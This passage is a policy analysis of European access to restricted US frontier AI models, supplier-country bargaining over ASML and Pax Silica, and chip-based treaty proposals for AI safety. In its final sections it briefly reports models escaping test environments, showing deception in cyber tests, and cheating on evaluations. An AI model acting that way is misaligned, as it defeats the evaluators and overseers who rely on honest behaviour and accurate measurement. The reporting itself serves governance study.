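The rule for restricted models would have produced a longer breach. American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, so the rule would have required equivalent European users to have it by 26 July. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access on 10 September, 46 days after that deadline. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic released that version only on 1 September and would have had until 1 October to provide it.

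Deciding who was at fault would still have been hard. Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May after European lobbying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), but talks on the terms then took months. Because each side could otherwise blame the other for a missed deadline, an agreement should settle in advance how European agencies will secure a restricted model and what the lab may see of their systems.

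The agreement also wouldn't cover models that a lab keeps for its own use. American customers wouldn't have access to them either, so the lab wouldn't have to offer them to Europeans, even if it used them to pull far ahead of every European company.

### When Washington overrules a lab's promise

A lab can promise a release date or a fair share of capacity, but it can't promise to disobey an export order, and commercial contracts usually excuse a company from obligations that a government forbids it to meet.

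The contract could instead make the lab pay even when its government caused the suspension. The lab would in effect be selling insurance. If it expected one cut-off every ten years and owed €2 billion each time, it would need at least €200 million a year to cover the risk, and would probably ask for more. The payouts would compensate customers and give the lab another reason to lobby against a suspension order. But they might do little to deter Washington, which would not be paying them.

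Customers would be better protected if the lab deposited its weights with an independent European body, which could run the model during an unlawful suspension. This arrangement, known as escrow, is common for ordinary software. It would let European data centres guarantee continued access to models already released. But the lab would have to keep the deposited copy up to date and trust the body to protect it from theft, and the US government would have to let the weights leave the country. An administration worried about foreign access to a model would be unlikely to approve that.

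The US government would therefore have to make promises of its own. It could publish a standing authorisation for approved European users, much as the EU lets companies export most controlled goods to the United States without individual licences. This would be quicker than a treaty, and labs would know whom they could lawfully serve. But a later administration could withdraw it, and Axios reports that the Commerce Department kept its power to restrict access after lifting the June controls. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse, but the government would give up some control over a technology it considers vital to national security.

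Any American government would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which was the reason Washington gave in June. If Washington alone decided when the exception applied, the guarantee would fail in the cases Europe most fears. The 14-day limit and the arbitration panel are meant to prevent this. Washington might ignore the panel, but it would then lose sites and delivery priority under terms it had accepted. Europe wouldn't first have to prove economic coercion.

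Europe would still need to write the penalties into its own law. A private contract cannot give a Dutch minister new grounds for refusing an export licence, but the EU has authority over trade policy and could probably pass a law to implement a treaty and its penalties. Governments would have to accept the risk of a dispute when they approved that law, before any cut-off happened. The lithography penalties would be slow, since a delayed machine affects the supply of accelerators about a year later. For a suspension lasting weeks, payments and the use of idle data centres would be more useful.

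### What has been agreed so far

No agreement made public by early December 2026 comes close to such a trade. The EU–US technology dialogue is the closest thing to a standing negotiation. On 19 May 2026, before the Anthropic order, the European technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) was still calling for the two sides to launch a digital dialogue. Axios reported that an EU delegation was in the United States in early July to settle the dialogue's scope, how often officials would meet and at what level. Axios expected the dialogue to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity.

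By 22 July U.S. and European business groups had welcomed a "U.S.-EU Technology Dialogue". U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope's *Joint Statement* (2026) lists the dialogue's subjects as AI governance, data flows, semiconductor supply chains and digital standards. Access to models isn't on the list, though it might come up under AI governance. The Commission has also ruled out offering the looser digital rules that Washington has repeatedly demanded. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Axios that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

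European access to restricted models has come from separate arrangements with individual labs, such as ENISA's with OpenAI and Anthropic. ENISA's arrangements are useful to Europe's cyber-defenders, but they cover only one agency. They also aren't evidence that trading supplies works, because no one has reported Europe offering machines or data-centre sites in return.

Pax Silica offers little more on access. Only the preamble to its San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". Leicht thought Britain's broader bargain with the United States, the Tech Prosperity Deal, pointed in the right direction, but noted that it had stalled.

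European leaders have mostly talked about building more in Europe. France and the Netherlands called in September for Europe to act on developing frontier models and getting access to them, but did not propose trading anything for that access. When EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, von der Leyen estimated that technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion in investment. The leaders will discuss AI again at Alden Biesen, in Belgium, on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

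## Whether a coalition of supplier countries would hold together

A country acting alone would take a large risk by offering Washington supplies in exchange for access to frontier models. The coalition that Europe 2031 recommends would spread this risk over about eight countries, and Taiwan would be a valuable addition because of TSMC. Suppliers gain leverage by acting together when buyers could otherwise switch between them. But the countries that could do the most to stop chip production also rely heavily on American protection, and Washington can offer each of them a separate deal.

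### What each country would bring and risk

The Netherlands would bring ASML to the coalition, and would suffer much of the harm if the coalition carried out a threat. ASML's machines need American parts, and the country relies on NATO, and so largely on the United States, for its defence. Washington could also offer the Dutch something valuable while giving up little, such as approving ASML's applications to service machines in China under the MATCH Act. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, finds that the United States prefers to deal with key European countries one at a time, starting with the Netherlands because of ASML. It links this preference to the US National Security Strategy, which, according to the analysis, treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage.

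Germany would mainly add political weight to the coalition, including its vote on any EU countermeasures, because its hold over ASML's optics and lasers gives it no threat separate from the Dutch one. American tariffs are an effective threat against Germany because its carmakers sell heavily in the United States, and it also depends on American nuclear protection.

France is freer to quarrel with Washington because it has its own nuclear weapons and builds much of its own military equipment. It could offer nuclear electricity and Mistral's models, but it controls no chokepoint in AI chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Mistral increasingly relies on two American companies, Nvidia for hardware and Microsoft as a financier and customer.

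Britain would contribute capital and its AI Security Institute's experience of testing models. Britain received $23.6 billion of venture capital in 2025, as much as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain combined, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. But its nuclear submarines carry American-built missiles, and its intelligence agencies work very closely with American ones. It could also lose the early access to frontier models that the AI Security Institute usually gets.

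Japan could do much more damage to chip production by withholding its photoresist, packaging film and coating machines. But American forces help defend Japan against China and North Korea, and its AI plans depend on American chips. Brookings reports that Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. An American export order could stop the project.

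South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and has better domestic AI to fall back on than most middle powers. Its science ministry credits it with eight notable AI models in 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China. But American troops help deter North Korea, and Samsung and SK Hynix own memory factories in China that can keep running only if the United States tolerates them. Washington could threaten to end their exemption from the MATCH Act if South Korea joined a coalition against the United States.

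Taiwan has one of the strongest chokepoints but very little freedom to use it, because it buys most of its weapons from the United States and would need American help against a Chinese attack. None of the other eight countries has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so even a treaty that included Taiwan would be awkward.

Canada and Norway would mostly contribute energy and raw materials, which would help the coalition to host data centres but not to stop chip production. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, and the two countries run their air defences jointly. Norway borders Russia and relies on NATO. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, could help pay for shared computing, though much of the money is in American shares.

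The nine countries' interests also conflict. A Dutch ban on EUV deliveries would hurt Taiwan and South Korea before it hurt any American lab. The countries disagree on China as well. Even the EU has no clear common position, as the Atlantic Council observes, so an offer to Washington that included tougher controls on China would divide the coalition before negotiations began.

### How a buyer can split two suppliers

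Suppose that two countries, A and B, supply nearly all of an important input and want guaranteed access to the buyer's AI models. The guarantee is worth 35 to each of them, and the buyer would lose 60 by giving it. If both suppliers withheld the input, the buyer would lose 100, so it would rather give the guarantee. If only one did, the buyer would lose 20 and would refuse. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the buyer believes the threat.

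| Outcome | A | B | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B stay together and get the guarantee | +35 | +35 | −60 |
| A accepts a separate deal worth 40 | +40 | 0 | −40 |

The separate deal might be lower tariffs or military support. A gains 5 by accepting it, and B gets nothing because its threat alone is too weak. The buyer saves 20, while the two suppliers together lose 30.

B could try to outbid the buyer, who would pay A up to 60, the amount the guarantee would cost the buyer. To match this, B would have to give A 25 of its own 35, leaving itself with 10. This is possible because the guarantee is worth 70 to the two suppliers together. But B's government would have to explain to its voters why A should get six times as much as B.

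If the suppliers distrust each other, the buyer can split them for much less. Suppose it offers 10 to whichever supplier signs first. If A is sure B will refuse, A should refuse too, because 35 is better than 10. If A expects B to sign, holding out will bring A nothing, so A should try to sign first. The suppliers may therefore race to accept an offer that both would have rejected if they had trusted each other.

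The supplier countries can protect themselves by making it expensive to leave the coalition. If a country that made a separate deal had to forfeit a deposit of 25, country A would want more than 60 to leave, and the buyer would not pay that. Governments are unlikely to give each other deposits, but a coalition could run shared data centres or joint purchasing contracts and exclude any member that left.

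Something similar happened with American tariffs in 2025, when Britain, Japan, the EU and South Korea negotiated separately. Britain settled first and got a basic rate of 10%. The other three accepted 15%. Japan also promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea promised $350 billion. Nobody knows whether they would have done better together, but once Britain had accepted its terms, the others had little reason to expect a common front.

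The MATCH Act could create the same problem for the Netherlands and Japan. If Japan adopted the American restrictions early in return for some favour, the Dutch would lose the support of the government whose complaint is most similar to theirs.

The example fits goods that can substitute for each other. EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory are not substitutes, so a separate deal with South Korea would not protect the buyer from a Dutch refusal. But it would leave the Netherlands to face American retaliation alone, which might be enough to stop the refusal.

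### Joining Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the best available evidence of how these governments behave, because it covers the same supply chain and most of the same countries. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore adopted a founding declaration at its launch in Washington in December 2025. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, but the Elcano Royal Institute counts both among the founders.

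*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a commentary by Bean for the think tank ORF America, describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States has a separate agreement with each partner in addition to the common declaration. Bean considers this flexible because it lets Washington draw on each country's strengths. The arrangement also suits a buyer that wants to keep its suppliers from bargaining together.

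The EU joined only after an internal dispute. On 27 March 2026 the member states did not authorise the Commission to negotiate the EU's entry, because France would have voted against, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. France denied being alone, saying that seven other governments also wanted clarification and were challenging the American refusal to negotiate (Agence Europe's *Pax Silica and semi-conductors* (2026)).

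The member states then settled for assurances. Paulic reports in *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* that the declaration is "not legally binding", that cooperation under it leaves the EU's regulatory autonomy intact, and that the Commission obtained explicit commitments that Pax Silica would not duplicate or replace the G7's work. The Commission then signed for the EU in June. The table shows how far each of the nine potential coalition members has gone, based on the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) and other sources.

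| Country | Founding declaration | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Member by June 2026 | Expected to sign, no signature reported |
| Germany | Member by June 2026 | Expected to sign, no signature reported |
| France | Only through the EU | No signature reported |
| Britain | Signed at launch | Signed |
| Japan | Signed at launch | Signed |
| South Korea | Signed at launch | Signed |
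| Taiwan | Takes part, but not counted as a member country | No signature reported |
| Canada | Guest at launch, not a member | No signature reported |
| Norway | Member by June 2026 | No signature reported |

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little. They will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, but the declaration doesn't define a trusted partner, set a deadline or include a penalty. A member could leave or ignore the promise without losing anything.

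Before the EU joined Pax Silica, the Elcano Royal Institute argued that it divides countries into allies, who would get priority in a disruption, and clients, who can only buy on Washington's terms. The American order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 counts against this, because it applied to citizens of Britain, Japan and South Korea just as it did to other foreigners, even though those countries had signed six months earlier.

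### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 the United States asked its partners to accept a broader text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It signed the declaration on 15 November with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

The declaration treats economic security as part of national security and covers much more than chips. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) ("US and nine countries sign AI supply-chain security declaration, EU prepares to follow"), its "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and know-how, along with the parts and methods needed to produce them. Its "critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The declaration does not create a common list of controlled goods or impose binding restrictions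 on exports to China.

European governments had objected before the signing. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists their concerns as vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy. The definitions matter even in a non-binding text. If the Dutch government agreed that the know-how needed to maintain a lithography machine was sensitive, it would find it harder to argue later that ASML should be free to use that know-how in China.

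"Super Intelligence" in the declaration appears to mean ordinary AI. Many researchers use the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but on 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies to official correspondence and policy documents. The new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

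The European objection is still reasonable. EU law regulates "artificial intelligence", and a second term for the same thing could cause disputes about which rules apply. Trump's order also gave officials until 28 November to propose a new American definition for Congress, so a government that signed on 15 November was accepting a term whose meaning in American law might soon change.

Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI* ("The 'San Francisco declaration' on the AI race comes to life") nevertheless reported that the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to sign within days. By early December, there was no public report that any of them had signed. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) still reported ten signatories on 3 December, but this is weak evidence because its text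 is dated 17 November.

Britain, Japan and South Korea signed before the EU's objections were settled. A coalition of suppliers would have tried to agree on changes first and refused to sign until Washington made them. The three may have had no complaint about the text, but their signatures left the EU with less power to change it.

Washington has paid little for this cooperation so far. Key4biz notes that the declaration allocates no money and no shares of production. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much, if anything, Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full sum would be a small fraction of what ASML could lose in a year under the MATCH Act. The declaration's five proposed working groups may produce something more substantial. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in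 Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, or by about mid-May 2027.

### Who depends on whom

Leicht thinks the United States and its partners in Pax Silica depend on each other, and that this can restrain Washington because it needs their machines, memory and materials. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI-governance researcher at Cambridge, thinks the dependence is one-sided because the United States can revoke access to American AI models.

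Ó hÉigeartaigh and Leicht disagree mainly about which dependence matters more, and the answer depends on how long the dispute lasts. Washington can cut off access to a model far sooner than withholding EUV machines could cause a chip shortage. South Korea could apply pressure faster by withholding memory chips, but it is also among the countries most exposed to American retaliation. Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading fits the evidence better for a dispute of weeks or months, while Leicht's would fit one of several years if the suppliers stayed together long enough for shortages to appear.

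Europe also has to worry that Washington and Beijing will make a deal without it. The Atlantic Council reports that European leaders fear any part of American policy could change in such a deal. The Nexperia dispute ended with one, which gives them some reason for this fear, even though that deal helped European carmakers.

Many governments seem to be hedging. A.J. Bhadelia, head of government affairs at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, told Axios that these governments have decided to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they can and "build around what we can't".

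### Pooling capabilities inside and alongside Pax Silica

Brookings turns this hedging into a plan it calls modular sovereignty. Middle powers would work inside Pax Silica on shared interests, such as securing supplies and resisting Chinese coercion. Alongside it, they would build the capabilities they need to keep a choice of supplier. They would share the most expensive parts, such as large training runs, computing sites, testing and carefully governed data, but each country would decide how to use the results.

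The plan concentrates on AI for factories, robots, hospitals, power grids and similar systems, where American companies are less dominant than in general-purpose models. China already accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, so the members would compete for customers who care more about security and legal control than about price. Member governments would promise to buy from one another's companies, giving those companies steady income and data from real use.

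Brookings opposes using lithography or memory to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation the plan is meant to avoid. It still expects the United States to react. Washington could attach conditions to accelerator exports, restrict foreign use of American cloud services, impose tariffs on chips or pressure countries that rely on it for defence. Brookings suggests protections including stockpiling accelerators, using several suppliers and choosing software that can move between clouds.

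This kind of coalition should be easier to hold together than one based on a threat, because its members could use the shared computing site from the day it opens, whereas a threat brings them nothing until the buyer gives in. A member that left for a separate deal would lose access to the site and its preferred place in the other members' procurement, a loss that would work like the forfeited deposit in the example above. However, the coalition would still depend on American chips, and the plan would not guarantee its members access to American frontier models.

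Washington may object even to this milder plan. Brookings cites an August Reuters report on a draft State Department letter warning governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The likely target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan, a Pax Silica member, had joined. But the draft does not name China, and American officials could apply the same wording to a European and Asian computing project. Reuters could not find out whether the department sent the letter.

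Money is a harder obstacle. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national programmes could provide tens of billions. In February 2025 the Commission hoped to put €20 billion into AI gigafactories, but the tender it opened in July 2026 offered at most €10 billion of public money. EU governments also compete over which country will host each computing site and whose company will lead.

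Middle powers find it much easier to agree on statements. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission jointly called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). At the Paris summit that launched the Tech Creators Coalition, the leaders of France, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia signed a joint pledge with its members to speed up European AI (CursDeGuvernare, *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*, "Eight European companies from France, Germany and the Netherlands"). Japan and South Korea, which Brookings wants as partners in the pooled effort, did not sign.

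## Using the chip supply chain to enforce safety rules on foreign labs

A lab can avoid most of the EU AI Act by keeping a model off the European market, but it can't train the model without chips. Two detailed proposals would attach safety rules to the supply of chips, so that the rules apply while a lab is still building a model. Both borrow from nuclear weapons treaties and depend on the cooperation of the United States, whose labs European governments most want to influence.

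### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. The new agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check whether each country enforced them on its own labs. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not certified, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports to countries that do not meet the IAEA's safeguards.

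The national rules would first require advance notice of large training runs. They could later require official approval of each run, stronger protection of model weights against theft, reports on how data centres use their chips, and independent testing before release.

Governments would keep a registry that gave every advanced AI chip its own identity number and recorded its owners from the factory until its destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would check a random sample of the registered chips. Sampling can work because a frontier training run takes so many chips that anyone cheating would have to divert a lot of them. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of noticing.

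Future chips could make enforcement easier. The time a chip takes to respond to a coded signal could show roughly where it is. A chip could also slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new digital permit.

If the agency found that a country fell short of the standards, members would stop selling it chips until it complied. Inspections inside data centres would come last, because governments and companies resist them. Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, and American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention. The IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its standard inspection terms.

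Belfield argues that the agreement needs only the few countries that dominate the supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Together they could put real pressure on a country that imported chips and let labs use them without supervision. They could hardly use the agreement against American labs without American consent, since Taiwan would have to refuse to ship chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, to the United States. Belfield considers whether allies could build frontier AI without the United States by pooling their chips, energy and talent, but calls this second-best. The East Asian members rely on American protection, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France would replace it.

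### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a proposed treaty. The treaty would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every intellectual task until it was safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each had a veto.

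The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and the treaty's technical staff could examine the training code and data. To prevent secret training, each country would have 120 days to declare every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one.

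Inspectors would also monitor high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging, and follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues list EUV machines among the first inputs to monitor. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could limit the number made worldwide each year.

The treaty would take most decisions about ASML's exports away from the Dutch government. ASML could not sell a machine even to a chipmaker in another member country without the consent of the whole council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Netherlands could ask for a seat in return, since the plan allows for adding countries with "specific leverage over AI development" to the council.

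Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor chipmaking machines. If a member broke the rules, the council could call for sanctions or make it give up chips. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The treaty would let members use sabotage or military force against a data centre as a last resort. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

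None of this could work without the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and they accept that neither government is yet willing to stop. A European embargo on lithography machines would be a poor substitute because it would not provide inspectors or control chips already in use.

### Why safety is harder to enforce than access

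Outsiders would find a broken safety promise much harder to detect than a cut-off of access. Chip registers and electricity meters help to enforce a limit on the size of training runs because they show how much computing a lab uses, but they don't reveal whether the lab ignored a worrying test result or rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Someone has to examine the training data, test the model and question the staff to find that out, so a government that controlled only the supply of machines would have to rely on the lab's own account.

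The chips that labs already own would also keep working. Belfield regards advanced chips as hard to stockpile, because a country that can't buy the next generation soon falls behind. That is true if its rivals can still buy new chips, but if ASML stopped supplying everyone, all the labs would have to use older chips and none would fall behind the others for lack of new ones.

Labs short of chips would also keep improving their training methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a lab with the same chips could train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. The draft treaty therefore also bans research into better training methods, but no supplier of chipmaking machines could enforce that ban. A chip shortage would slow the labs, because they now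 benefit from more chips as well as better methods, but it would not stop them from building dangerous models.

A European government would also find it hard to punish a single lab. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers, and Nvidia and the cloud companies largely decide which labs get the finished accelerators. An export ban on the machines would hurt careful labs as much as careless ones, so no lab could escape it by behaving better than its rivals.

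A government that relies on a lab's models also weakens itself when it punishes the lab. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's deliveries because an American lab had refused an inspection, it could lose access to the lab's models long before the lab ran short of chips. Dutch testers would then lose their best way to find out whether the models were dangerous.

### Whether access helps with safety

*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, two members of a working group on AI governance at Uppsala University, warns that access is only part of the problem. It points out that regaining access to Anthropic's models did nothing to address the escape of OpenAI and Anthropic models from their test environments in July. It argues that safety requires influence over how developers train and test models and how fast they proceed. A country like Sweden can't get that influence by renting models,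 and if it avoids foreign models, it risks falling behind economically and militarily.

One proposal is for mid-sized economies to build frontier models together. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, and others could bring chips or data. With distributed training, data centres in several countries can work on one model, so the partners would not need a single giant site. But developers have not yet shown that the newest distributed techniques work at the scale of the largest models, and pooling would not add to Europe's small stock of chips. The proposal's proponents also concede that a partnership would not automatically put safety first, although it could avoid some of the competitive pressure on private labs.

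Their own examples are the best evidence against their argument. Britain's AI Security Institute said that Mythos 5's behaviour in cyber tests showed the risks of autonomy and deception more clearly than anything it had seen before in the real world. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in June that an OpenAI model cheated so much on tests that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. Outsiders can make such discoveries only if they can use the models. Otherwise, they have to rely on what the labs choose to publish.

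Testers therefore need access to check foreign models, but access is not enough, because a tester who finds a danger can't make the lab retrain the model. Members of the proposed partnership could require retraining only for models they built themselves. Access for independent evaluators is a more realistic first step toward influencing American and Chinese labs, and a group of governments asked for it in September 2026.

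### The Finnish-Norwegian initiative

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, help with verification and call governments together when models crossed capability thresholds.

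Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. It also contains no request for labs to slow down. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* ("22 states back the call to keep artificial intelligence under human control") reports that Stubb would prefer a body within the UN but was keeping other options open so that nobody would reject the idea for that reason alone.

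The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) They included Jetten and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whose countries are home to ASML and Zeiss. But Belfield's agreement depends on five supplier countries, and only the Netherlands was on the list. Britain, France and China were also missing.

Von der Leyen signed for the Commission. On 29 September Virkkunen said the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite American resistance, according to the Armenian site mitk.am. Two weeks earlier she had called a global deal to slow AI down unrealistic, because someone would always want to go faster, EFE reported in *Vicepresidenta de la CE no ve realista un acuerdo global* ("Commission vice-president does not see a global agreement as realistic"). She thought common safety rules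 mattered more. The Commission's aim is therefore much closer to Belfield's agency than to the superintelligence treaty.

Washington opposes global controls on AI. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that Trump dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax on 14 September. On 23 September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence, the administration's new name for AI (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). He wanted each country to regulate for itself.

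American officials take the same position in Pax Silica, where they discuss the chip supply chain with allies. At its June summit, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). China is more open to international oversight, at least in public. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose it within the UN framework.

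Some governments and companies have acted without waiting for a new institution. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November Finland joined a declaration in Paris whose supporters promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents.

The September call doesn't mention chips, lithography or export controls. At the launch, Stubb said guardrails were in the interest of both the United States and China, and didn't speak of withholding supplies from them. A participant may have linked chip supplies to AI safety rules in private or in a later speech. Jetten would be the obvious person, but when he declined in December to rule out using ASML's position, the dispute was about American export controls, not the safety of AI models.

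The Netherlands could also help with verification without threatening anyone. ASML already monitors its installed EUV machines remotely. If chipmakers agreed to share how many wafers those machines processed, a safety body could estimate the maximum number of AI chips they might have made and compare it with the number that data-centre owners declared. The estimate would be rough because the same machines also make phone chips. Chipmakers would also be reluctant to reveal their output.
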